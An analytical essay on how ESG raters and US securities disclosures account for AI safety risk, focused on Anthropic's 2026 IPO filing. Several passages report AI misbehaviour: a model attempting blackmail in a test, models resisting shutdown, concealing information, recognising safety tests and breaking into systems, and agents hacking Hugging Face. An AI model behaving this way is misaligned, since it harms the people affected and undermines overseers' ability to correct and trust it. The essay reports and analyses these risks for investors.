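The manageable share, the portion of a risk that Sustainalytics считает a company can manage, may be the best place to account for AI safety. Sustainalytics lists five things that can make a risk unmanageable: inherent product characteristics, the limits of technology, human error, outside actors and complex systems. All five apply to advanced AI. Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence would be a good reason to set the share low. But Sustainalytics sets one share for a whole subindustry. If most companies in that subindustry sell payroll or accounting software,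 a share that suits them could be far too high for Anthropic.

### Anthropic's High rating

Sustainalytics published its assessment of Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before trading began. A High rating means a score from 30 to just under 40. Lupu (2026), in *Sustainalytics*, identifies product governance, data privacy and cybersecurity, and business ethics as the three main drivers.

Business ethics weighs heavily in the rating, and Lupu thinks it may be Anthropic's most important ESG issue in the long term. She is concerned about conflicts of interest because Anthropic depends on a few suppliers of computing power, some of which also invest in it and compete with it. Morningstar estimates that nearly $500 billion of Anthropic's $819 billion of computing commitments, about 61%, is with companies that have AI ambitions of their own, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. If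 Google raised its prices, for example, Anthropic's directors would be negotiating with a shareholder that also competes for Anthropic's customers.

On product governance, Lupu mentions harmful outputs, misuse and the growing autonomy of AI systems. She also points to the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Anthropic, opened in September, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI after its AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. She credits Anthropic with having a safety and risk committee on its board, certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities.

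These safeguards are evidence that Anthropic has a formal system for managing risk, but weaker evidence that the system would prevent a disaster. An auditor can certify that a company has a procedure for testing models even if the tests miss a capability that could cause a disaster. Lupu similarly writes that investors need evidence that controls work as intended.

She found that Anthropic discloses meaningful information about safety, privacy and cybersecurity, but less about conflicts of interest, intellectual property and its compliance controls. It also publishes no comprehensive ESG report. Johnson reports in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* (2026) that other researchers and investors were raising concerns about Anthropic just before its listing.

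Sustainalytics bases the management score on the evidence its analysts can find, so Anthropic could probably lower its risk rating simply by publishing a good policy on conflicts of interest. The policy would help shareholders but would not make Anthropic's models safer.

Going public may, however, raise the risk score. Sustainalytics gives a listed company 7 points of exposure for corporate governance and 2 for stakeholder relations. It gives a private company 5 points for stakeholder relations and does not apply its usual corporate governance assessment. On those figures, listing adds 4 points of exposure. If 90% of that exposure is manageable and the company manages 60% of the manageable part, listing adds about 1.8 points of unmanaged risk. Lupu used data from 16 November, three days before trading began.

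A developer can have a High risk rating from Sustainalytics and still be the safest in the industry. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, ranked Anthropic first of nine AI companies for safety, but gave it only a C+, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Sustainalytics compares Anthropic with companies of every kind, most of which do not make products that could help someone build a weapon.

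### MSCI, ISS and S&P Global

The other large ESG raters also include AI safety within broader issues.

| Rater | Scale | How it compares companies | Whose losses count | Where AI safety fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainalytics | 0 upwards; lower is better | One scale for all industries | The company's | Product governance; data privacy and cybersecurity |
| MSCI | AAA to CCC | Against industry peers | The company's | Product safety and quality; privacy and data security |
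| ISS | A+ to D- | One scale, with a different pass mark for some industries | The company's and society's | Product safety; data privacy and information security |
| S&P Global | 0 to 100; higher is better | Criteria and weights vary by industry | The company's and society's | Criteria for products, privacy and security |

MSCI scores a company from 0 to 10 on the issues it considers important for the industry. It weights those scores, adds them up, adjusts the total against the company's peers, and then assigns a letter grade. MSCI retired version 4.3 of its core method in March 2026, but its grades are still relative to the industry.

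A developer's rating can therefore depend as much on the choice of peers as on its safeguards. Standard industry classifications group Microsoft with software companies, and Alphabet and Meta with internet media companies. SpaceX could be grouped with aerospace manufacturers, which would have no models like xAI's Grok. An investor could not conclude that a developer rated A had safer models than one rated BBB.

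ISS rates companies on a scale from A+ (4.00) to D- (1.00), using about 100 indicators for each company. ISS's *Corporate Rating Methodology and Research Process* (2026) puts product safety, data privacy and responsible marketing in one topic, under customer and product responsibility. Board oversight of risk comes under corporate governance. ISS gives "Prime" status to companies that reach a pass mark of B-, C+ or C, which is higher for riskier industries.

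Averaging has much the same effect at ISS as at Sustainalytics. If ISS gave product safety a hypothetical weight of 10%, a developer whose product safety score fell from the best possible, 4.00, to the worst, 1.00, would see its total fall by 0.30. The scale has 12 grades, so the developer would drop by only about one grade, perhaps from B to B-.

ISS applies double materiality, so it could include harm that never costs the developer anything. But its researchers have described the dangers of AI mostly as those of ordinary products. Arns, Srivatsava and Fünning (2024), in *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence & ESG*, discuss privacy, physical safety, discrimination and jobs. They suggest that loss of privacy may be the biggest harm and that threats to physical safety matter most in mass markets such as cars. They identify 21 industries where AI in products may carry higher risks. They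 also recommend quality management, which suits a car's braking software better than a model that outsiders might use to attack hospitals. *Unsafe AI is the latest ESG risk for investment portfolios* (2024), published by ISS's sister business STOXX, treats unsafe AI as mainly a social risk, both for developers and for the companies that use their systems.

S&P Global sells ESG scores, separate from its credit ratings, based on a yearly questionnaire and public information. S&P's *How an engaged, transparent approach provides a higher quality view* (2026) says the company considers both financial risk and effects on society, and publishes its criteria and weights. It criticises other raters for changing their methods abruptly and for rewarding disclosure more than results. S&P is advertising its own product, but its criticism about disclosure is relevant to AI developers, since a developer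 can publish hundreds of pages about safety and still have repeated incidents.

Sustainalytics' analysts also focus on other matters when they write about the big technology companies. *The ESG Risks Clouding the Magnificent Seven's AI Boom* (Richter, October 2026) covers Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and four others, and mainly discusses emissions, water, staff, local opposition to data centres, cybersecurity, privacy and business ethics. For example, Sustainalytics estimated that Meta's emissions path was consistent with 2.3°C of global warming.

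Three years earlier, Morningstar's *Beware of the ESG Risks in These 8 AI Companies* used Sustainalytics' scores and share valuations to pick companies with AI businesses. Microsoft ranked near the top, while Meta had greater ESG risk and a less attractive share price. Because the ranking reflected each company's whole business, and AI brought in only a small part of its revenue, it offers little evidence about whose models were safer. It is also too old to use for a decision today.

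### What happens after an incident

ESG raters track scandals and accidents, which they call controversies or events, and update these records faster than the rest of a rating. Sustainalytics revises its controversy research as events occur but changes its list of issues and their weights only once a year. A developer's rating could therefore worsen within days of an accident but take months to reflect the safeguards the developer adds afterwards.

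Sustainalytics puts events into categories from 0 (no evidence of an incident) to 5 (most severe). Each event enters the management calculation as a score of zero, and more serious events get more weight. Suppose a developer has a management score of 60 for product governance, and a serious incident gets a weight of 30% (an invented figure). The new score is 70% of 60, or 42. If the developer has 10 points of exposure, 90% of them manageable, its unmanaged risk rises from 4.6 to 6.2 points. Analysts may also raise the developer's beta because of the event, which would increase the total further.

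If a category 4 or 5 event concerns an issue that analysts had not considered material for the company, the issue becomes material and normally adds 6 or 8 points of exposure. Sustainalytics has a similar rule for unpredictable events that affect many companies at once. It used the rule for the war in Ukraine and could use it after an AI disaster that led governments to restrict the whole industry. Both rules add points only after the event has happened.

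Sustainalytics' controversy ratings give more weight to societal harm than the rest of its method does. Its *Methodology Disclosure Archive* describes these ratings as covering media-reported cases that may involve both financial risk and effects on society. An attack on a hospital using a developer's model could therefore lower the developer's management score because patients suffered, even if nobody sued. If no journalist connected the attack with the model, Sustainalytics would probably miss it.

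Among the other raters, ISS can downgrade a company because of a controversy, and MSCI marks the most serious cases with a red flag. *Hazardous substances* (2026), S&P Global's study of the chemical industry, mentions that the firm uses a Media and Stakeholder Analysis to identify cases.

Two older cases show that ESG analysts can spot a risk before an incident or miss it. In August 2016, MSCI cut Equifax to its lowest grade, CCC, because of weak data security, about a year before the company disclosed its huge data breach. Moody's did not change Equifax's credit rating even after the breach. In September 2015, by contrast, Volkswagen was named the leader of the car industry in the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices. Days later, US regulators announced that its diesel cars contained software to cheat emissions tests. The company behind the index, whose questionnaire S&P Global now runs, removed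 Volkswagen within weeks.

The difference may lie in what outsiders could observe. Analysts could find signs of poor data security at Equifax, but Volkswagen was hiding its software while giving good answers about its environmental management. An AI developer's safety problems could be of either kind. Outsiders can test a public model for some weaknesses, but they depend on the developer to tell them how its unreleased models behave.

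### Why ESG raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared six ESG raters, including Sustainalytics, MSCI and a business that S&P Global later bought. It measured agreement by correlation, where 1 means two raters' scores move together perfectly and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The credit ratings of Moody's and S&P have a correlation above 0.9.

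"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" sorts hundreds of indicators into common categories to find out why raters disagree. Differences in measurement account for 56% of the disagreement, as when one rater judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Differences in scope, meaning which subjects a rater includes, account for 38%, and differences in the weight given to each subject account for 6%. The paper also finds a "rater effect": a rater who gives a company a good score in one category tends to give it good scores in others.

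An invented example shows how much the choice of measure could affect an AI developer's score. Suppose two raters each give AI safety a weight of 15% and score everything else about a developer at 60 out of 100. One judges safety by the developer's published policies and gives it 80, for a total of 63. The other counts incidents and gives it 20, for a total of 54. The totals differ by nine points even though the weights are the same. If both raters gave safety 80 but weighted it at 10% and 20%, their totals would be 62 and 64, a difference of only two points.

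Better disclosure may not lead raters to agree. A 2022 study by Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more about ESG matters. Raters may all rely on similar assumptions when a company publishes little, while more disclosure gives each of them more material to interpret in its own way. Anthropic's long safety reports could have the same effect, because one analyst may see a list of dangerous behaviours as a sign of honesty and another may see it as a record of failures.

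ESG ratings can be useful even when raters disagree. Investors likewise read share analysts who disagree about what companies are worth. Serafeim and Aaron Yoon found that the average of several ESG ratings helped to predict future ESG news about a company, but less well when the raters disagreed. Most of that news was about ordinary events such as fines and accidents. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check in this way whether ESG ratings predict one. Averaging four ratings of a developer may reduce random error, but the average will still leave out any danger that all four omit.

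### The EU's rules for ESG raters

The EU's regulation on ESG ratings has applied since 2 July 2026. The European Securities and Markets Authority supervises ESG raters that operate in the EU, as it does credit rating agencies. These raters must publish information about their methods and data and state whether a rating measures financial risk, effects on society or both. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance results into one score must also disclose the weights.

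The rules should prevent fund buyers from making the common mistake of taking good ESG ratings as a sign that a fund's companies do little harm, when the rater measured only the danger to those companies' profits. In Anthropic's case, the rules would make clear that Sustainalytics' High rating is a warning to investors about the company's value.

The regulation also addresses conflicts of interest, for example by restricting the consulting that raters can sell to the companies they rate. Sustainalytics sells companies licences to use their own ratings commercially. It also sells them reports on how they compare with competitors.

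The EU does not tell raters which method to use. A rater may still count the risk of AI catastrophe under product governance, give it a small weight or leave it out, as long as it explains its method. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that differences in weights are the smallest source of disagreement between raters, so disclosing weights explains little of that disagreement. Investors would learn more from seeing the indicators, such as whether a rater gives points for having a safety policy or for stopping a dangerous release.

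### Silicon Boundaries: counting harm to society

On 3 November 2026, about two weeks before Sustainalytics published its rating, Ben Caldecott and Jakob Thomä published an assessment of Anthropic that starts with AI's effects on society. The University of Oxford's sustainable finance group hosts their framework, Silicon Boundaries. The framework has 45 boundaries in nine categories, including political stability, health, security, employment, human rights and the environment. Each boundary is a threshold beyond which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits.

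Caldecott (2026) reports in *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?* that Anthropic's business directly affects 20 of the 45 boundaries. It may ease the pressure on four and add to it on eight, and its record on the other eight is mixed.

Caldecott and Thomä use "safe operating space" to mean the range of AI use that society can absorb. A developer can change both how people use AI and how much AI use society can absorb. The table gives some of Caldecott and Thomä's examples.

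| | May help | May harm |
|---|---|---|
| How people use AI | Refusing to allow fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance; blocking some help with biological and chemical weapons; calling for limits on the pace of development | Buying so much computing power that it needs to find uses for it; releasing new models faster than institutions can adapt; replacing workers faster than they find new jobs |
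| How much AI use society can absorb | Letting two outside evaluators publish findings without its approval, subject to redactions; publishing reports on risks and incidents; a fund that could support displaced workers | Answering questions so that people no longer visit the publishers behind the answers; concentrating economic power; financial ties that could spread losses |

Both assessments discuss Anthropic's ties with its suppliers, but they focus on risks to different people. Lupu asks whether a supplier that is also an investor and a competitor could take advantage of Anthropic's shareholders. Caldecott is concerned that losses at one company could spread to the others and then through the financial system. Some of his other concerns, such as independent publishers losing readers, might never reduce Anthropic's value but would matter to a universal owner that also held shares in newspapers.

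The number of boundaries is a poor guide to total harm. Blocking help with a biological weapon could save millions of lives, while taking readers from a website costs its owner money, yet each could change the count by one. Subtracting the four good results from the eight bad ones therefore would not show that Anthropic does more harm than good. Caldecott does not make that claim, and he describes his diagrams of how Anthropic could affect the safe operating space as illustrations, not estimates.

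Thresholds are also hard to set. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air and estimate how much warming it causes, but there is no comparable way to measure how much job loss or surveillance a democracy can absorb before AI's harm exceeds its benefits. Caldecott and Thomä can argue that Anthropic pushes society towards a boundary or away from it, but they would find it much harder to show how close the boundary is.

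Anthropic's effect is also difficult to separate from that of its competitors. If Anthropic stopped selling tools that replace office workers, some customers would buy similar tools from OpenAI or Google, and many of the same people would lose their jobs. Anthropic's contribution is the difference between what happens and what would happen without the company, and nobody can observe that difference.

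An AI system that escaped human control and did enormous damage could cross most of the 45 boundaries at once, and a list that covers them one at a time does not easily show such an event. Assessors who include society's losses therefore still need to ask how bad the worst case is and how likely it is. They could report a few severe scenarios separately, each with its own range of probabilities.

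Caldecott and Thomä also depended on what Anthropic discloses. They found no figures for its energy use, emissions or water consumption in its publications or prospectus, and urged investors to demand these figures. A proposed permit for a gas-powered site in West Virginia, reportedly for Anthropic, would allow up to about 11 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, though actual emissions could be much lower. Grist's *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels* also reports a $3.4 billion deal for gas engines to power data centres. Outsiders still have to estimate Anthropic's emissions from permits and press reports, even though emissions are among the easiest of its effects to measure.

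## What AI developers tell investors in prospectuses and annual reports

Rating agencies and ESG analysts depend heavily on company disclosures. US law attaches its heaviest penalties to the disclosures a company makes when it first sells shares to the public. An AI developer can discuss human extinction in a blog post at little legal risk, but its directors have to sign the Form S-1 it files for that sale, and investors who lose money can sue over anything important the form left out.

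### Why prospectuses contain so many warnings

SEC rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky, and to explain how each one affects the business or the shares. The company doesn't have to explain how a risk affects anyone else. A warning about AI may therefore describe harm to the public, but it has to explain how that harm could affect the business or its shares.

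The same rules discourage long risk sections. A company whose risk factors run past 15 pages must add a summary of up to two pages, and it must put generic risks, which could apply to any business, at the end under their own heading. Anthropic's risk factors run to 93 pages, more than six times the threshold. Companies accept the extra work because leaving out a risk can cost them far more.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement contains a false statement of material fact or omits a material fact that it should have included. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot use this defence.

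Anthropic raised roughly $81 billion at $83 a share, excluding private sales. If the price fell by 30%, to $58.10, because the company had not disclosed a serious safety failure, investors could claim up to $24.90 a share, or a total of about $24 billion. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first day could claim only for the loss below $83. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that part of the fall had another cause.

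The incentive is weaker for annual reports. Investors who sue over an annual report usually rely on the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, and must show that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements, though a half-truth can.

Forecasts are another reason for long warnings. Since 1995, US law has protected a listed company that, for example, wrongly predicts strong sales of its next model, if it gave meaningful warnings alongside the forecast or if investors cannot prove that it knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection, so a company selling shares to the public for the first time has to rely on an older doctrine, developed by judges, under which warnings can keep a forecast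 from being misleading if they are specific enough.

Before Anthropic's filing, the website The State of AI pointed out that talking about existential risk had done the company little harm and had even helped set its products apart. In a share sale, however, the company could frighten buyers by being candid about the risk or be sued for understating it.

A warning can also mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders could misuse its users' data when one already had. The Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

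Anthropic's IPO filing presents "behaviour resembling blackmail" as a concern about advanced future systems and does not claim that Claude behaves this way now, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. But Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer during a test. A shareholder could argue that presenting the behaviour as a future possibility understates what has already happened. Anthropic could answer that behaviour in an artificial test is different from behaviour in use, and that it had already published the result. It is less open to this criticism over the break-ins of 2026, because the filing cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

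### The SEC's position on AI

The SEC has relied on these general rules instead of writing separate ones for AI. Under Gary Gensler, who chaired it until January 2025, it mainly pursued "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about the use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had overstated what their AI did for clients. A developer that understated the dangers of its AI would present nearly the opposite problem.

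In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies disclose how they define AI, how their boards oversee it, and its material effects on their operations and products. Gensler's successor, Paul Atkins, prefers broad principles under which each company decides what is material to its investors. AI developers therefore have no standard form for reporting their safety spending, test results or incidents, so investors cannot easily compare developers.

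The SEC requires a listed company to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But the rule covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data. If a developer's AI agent left a test environment and broke into a hospital's network, the developer might not have to report the incident under this rule, because the damage would be at the hospital. It might still have to disclose the break-in under other rules, for instance if it was selling shares at the time.

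### The warnings in Anthropic's S-1

Reuters obtained a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September 2026, a month before the company published it. Risk factors filled about 80 of the 261 pages in the draft's main body (31%), while the description of the business filled only 48, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). For SpaceX, risk factors filled about 38 of the main body's 277 pages (14%).

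Risk factors took up 93 of the public version's 335 pages, or 28%. The two percentages for Anthropic use different page totals, so the lower one is not evidence that the company cut its warnings. The risk factors section contains more than 70,000 words, which would take most people nearly five hours to read.

The length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor guide to danger. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they go public. Many pages of Anthropic's disclosures cover matters such as competition and chip supplies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also mentions the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation.

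The four warnings most directly related to catastrophic harm are that people could lose control of a model, that outsiders could use one to make weapons, that models can recognise safety tests, and that models now help build their successors.

**Loss of control.** Anthropic told investors that its models could resist being shut down, conceal information or break into other organisations' systems. More autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", according to a passage quoted by Boston 25 News. Investors could lose money through the resulting lawsuits, regulation and loss of trust. Anthropic adds that it could face the same consequences if people merely believed a model was manipulating them, whether or not anyone came to harm.

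Anthropic also presents harm caused by AI agents as a financial risk to the company. It lists bodily injury, damage to expensive equipment and the release of hazardous substances among the harms an agent could cause. It warns that customers could sue even if they had set up and supervised the agent themselves, because courts have not settled who is responsible for an agent's decisions. If an agent opened the wrong valve at a chemical plant and injured people nearby, the main issue for Anthropic's shareholders would be which company had to pay.

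**Weapons.** Anthropic warned that people could use its models to develop biological or chemical weapons, and that its business would suffer if such misuse caused damage or if its safeguards failed to prevent the misuse. This warning is more useful to investors than most because Anthropic names weak points. Its filters and monitoring systems could become outdated, users could get around them, and staff could switch them off by accident, NDTV Profit reports. Identity checks also vary with how customers access the models. An analyst could ask how much of Anthropic's revenue comes through the channels with the weakest checks.

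In the draft, Anthropic said that a model may be aware that it is being evaluated, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities in training, and that the company might discover them only after release, when they had already caused serious incidents. It said that failing to manage such risks could damage its brand and finances.

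This warning also weakens the other safety evidence an investor might use. Suppose, as an invented example, that one model in ten is dangerous and that the tests catch 90% of dangerous models without raising false alarms. A model that passes then has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the tests and behave well during them, the tests catch only 45%, and a model that passes has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous. An investor would need to know how often models recognise tests, but the passages journalists have quoted do not give a rate.

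**Using models to develop new models.** Anthropic uses Claude in its own research and development. It warned that a model could pass its flaws on to later models, where they would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that development could become too fast for the company to evaluate and protect new models. It told shareholders that these risks make safety incidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation more likely.

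But automated research is also central to Anthropic's business plan. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets its models to improve themselves. Shareholders therefore face losses if automated research moves too fast for the safety staff or too slowly for the market. In the draft, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models, which it depends on for revenue, as inherent to staying at the frontier.

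Anthropic gave investors one concrete example of slowing down when it disclosed in October that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Investors can learn more about the company's priorities from that example than from a general statement that safety matters.

Anthropic describes possible harm to the models themselves as a commercial risk. Its staff have debated whether Claude could have moral status. The company warns that if the public came to believe it did, governments might restrict how the company uses Claude, and critics might accuse the company of "digital slavery". An investor can assess that risk without deciding whether Claude has moral status, because the cost depends on what voters and regulators believe.

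### How direct the existential warning is

Thezvi objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, without naming who might cause it. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wants to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company.

Thezvi's criticism is fair for the sentences about extinction but too strong for the risk factors as a whole, because other parts of the draft are more direct. In them, Anthropic said that "our development of highly advanced models" could increase the risk that its models cause harm, and acknowledged that people inside the company had raised concerns about catastrophic risk.

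The warnings appear alongside frequent promises. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times, defined as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Anthropic then tells investors that it cannot assure them it will achieve this purpose. The disclaimer protects the company if a shareholder later complains that it did not deliver the promised benefits.

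### What the filing leaves out

None of the four warnings, as journalists have quoted them, includes a probability or an estimate of the loss. The company told investors that concerns existed "within our organization", but the quoted passage contains no estimate like the one Evan Hubinger had published.

US accounting rules don't require a company's financial statements to include the general danger that a future model might hurt someone. The rules cover only situations that already exist, such as a claim from an injured customer. The company must record an expected loss from such a situation if the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in the notes to its accounts.

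Investors can estimate some of the consequences of an incident themselves. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* reports that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts. Anthropic's revenue that year was almost $4.6 billion, so it would have lost a little over $1 billion in revenue if both had left after an incident. Investors can update this estimate each year from the company's accounts, but they have no comparable source for the chance of an incident.

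Anthropic has good reasons not to publish a probability. Like a rating agency, it would struggle to defend one figure over another, and lawyers could use its choice of figure against it after an incident. A range would be more honest, and Anthropic could explain which events would raise or lower its estimate. But no rule requires this disclosure, and a company that published a range would probably look more dangerous than a rival that published nothing.

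### How much Anthropic spends on safety

Wang and Soni found that the draft prospectus gave no figure for total safety spending. Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said its returns were unclear. The company said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, skilled staff and safety. It also said it believed the market would reward companies for building reliable and secure AI.

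The best available figure is from a blog post that Anthropic published on 17 September 2026, before the prospectus: about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic called these figures conservative because any work that helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. A project to make models follow instructions more reliably, for example, might count entirely as capability.

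Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the figures as 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources. The percentages cover research and exclude the computing power that serves customers, so this description is easy to misread.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, it spent about $356 million on safety in those six months.

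| First half of 2026 | Amount | $356 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for training, research and internal use (estimate) | $5.93 billion | 6.0% |
| All computing and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 4.0% |
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | 2.2% |

The true amount could be quite different. One week in July may not represent six months, and the $5.93 billion includes internal uses that Anthropic may not have counted as research. The calculation also leaves out safety researchers' pay and spending on security staff and on the filters that check customers' requests. The 6% therefore does not measure the share of Anthropic's whole budget that goes to safety, which could be higher or lower.

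Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides computing power between training, research and customers. It treats its chips as one shared pool, and customers want more capacity than the company has. A safety experiment therefore uses chips that the company could use to earn immediate revenue. If Anthropic published safety's share of computing power each quarter, measured the same way each time, shareholders could see whether that share falls when customer demand rises.

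The September post contained other numbers that investors could follow over time. Anthropic screens the actions of its internal research agents before they take effect, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 actions. Investors cannot tell from this number alone whether the agents were dangerous or the filter was strict, but a sudden rise would give them a reason to ask questions.

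### SpaceX and the other developers

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before its shares began trading, has about three pages on the regulation of the company's AI products and its social network, X. Most of the harms those pages describe come from content, such as sexual images made without consent, false information and abuse.

| Warning | Anthropic: harm to others | Anthropic: cost to the business | SpaceX's passage on AI and X |
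|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Models resist shutdown, deceive people or break into systems | Lawsuits, regulation, lost trust | Absent, apart from the words "AI deception" in a list |
| Weapons | Outsiders make biological or chemical weapons | Damage to the business if safeguards fail | Absent |
| Models that recognise tests | Dangerous capabilities go unnoticed until after release | Safety incidents, harm to brand and finances | Absent |
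| Models that build their successors | Flaws spread, and development outruns safety checks | Incidents, government intervention, damaged reputation | Absent |

SpaceX mentions laws that address catastrophic AI risk, including California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. It warns that such laws could raise its costs, delay or stop new systems, or force it to remove features. SpaceX does not explain in this passage which dangers led legislators to pass the laws.

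SpaceX was more specific about harms that had already occurred. It told investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry heightened risks of explicit content, exploitation and legal action. The company also disclosed investigations into sexualised images made with Grok, some of them allegedly of children, and lawsuits that sought to represent large groups of victims. Regulators had already cut off its access to certain markets.

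SpaceX also cited the Irish Data Protection Commission's inquiry of February 2026 and said that Apple or Google could remove its apps for breaking their rules. An analyst can follow each of these matters and estimate what it might cost. The passage also shows that SpaceX chose to offer the riskier modes, so investors can ask how much revenue they bring in. Anthropic's warnings cover more severe harms, but most of them would be harder for an analyst to track.

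The established technology companies have long described AI risk in broader terms. Microsoft has warned in its annual reports that flawed AI could harm "individuals, customers, or society" and that this could lead to legal liability and damage its reputation. Alphabet has warned since 2019 that AI can raise ethical, technological and legal problems that hurt its brands and reduce demand. Either warning could cover loss of control or weapons misuse, but also minor failures such as bad recommendations from a chatbot.

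Meta's annual report for 2024 lists its AI risks as harmful content, inaccuracy, bias, discrimination, toxicity, product liability, infringement of intellectual property, defamation, privacy, cybersecurity and export controls. SpaceX's prospectus contains nearly the same list in nearly the same order, with a few additions such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users. The list is general enough to fit companies with different models and safeguards, so investors learn very little about either company from it.

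These companies also have less reason to be specific. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta went public many years ago, so the strict liability that applies to a new prospectus does not normally apply to their annual reports. An AI incident is also less likely to be material for a company that earns most of its money elsewhere. A $2 billion claim would be more than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but a very small share of Alphabet's. If a large developer and a smaller one released equally dangerous models, only the smaller one might have to tell investors about the danger.

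Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The best-known legal risks they had to explain to investors were that the US government had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist a year earlier and that Disney and other film studios were suing MiniMax for copyright infringement. Investors can look up how earlier blacklistings and copyright suits ended, but they have no past cases to look up for a model that hides its abilities during a test.

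### Studies of AI warnings across US companies

Thousands of companies that do not build advanced models now warn investors about AI. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies for AI-related keywords and read passages to see which risks the companies described. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024.

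Companies most often warned of legal and competitive risks. They also paid growing attention to risks that affect society, such as cyberattacks and fraud. The researchers found that many of the warnings were generic or lacked detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

The Conference Board, a business research group, and the data company ESGAUGE looked only at the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In 2025 they found that 72% of these companies disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. Companies most often cited damage to reputation (38%), followed by cybersecurity (20%). The higher overall share is unsurprising, since large companies have more lawyers and more uses for AI, and the figures are a year newer.

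Neither count measures how dangerous AI has become. A restaurant chain that warns of a faulty chatbot adds as much to the total as a developer that warns of extinction. Some of the rise also probably reflects imitation. Lawyers copy warnings from other companies, partly because a company that omits a risk its competitors mention will look careless in court.

Counting generic warnings requires a definition that a computer or a reader can apply consistently. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) used software to count names, places, dates and amounts in companies' risk factors. Share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports whose risk factors contained more of these details. By this measure, SpaceX's sentence about the Irish inquiry is specific and its list of harms is generic. But the measure would miss some useful warnings, such as Anthropic's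 sentence about models that recognise when they are being tested. That sentence contains no name, date or amount, yet investors can learn from it how the company's main safety checks could fail.

### A separate statement for the public

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, has proposed that AI developers publish a separate public risk statement. Securities filings serve people deciding whether to buy, hold or sell shares. Someone who lives near a chemical plant run by AI agents has different questions, such as how likely an accident is and whom to call. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic's warnings raise "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences".

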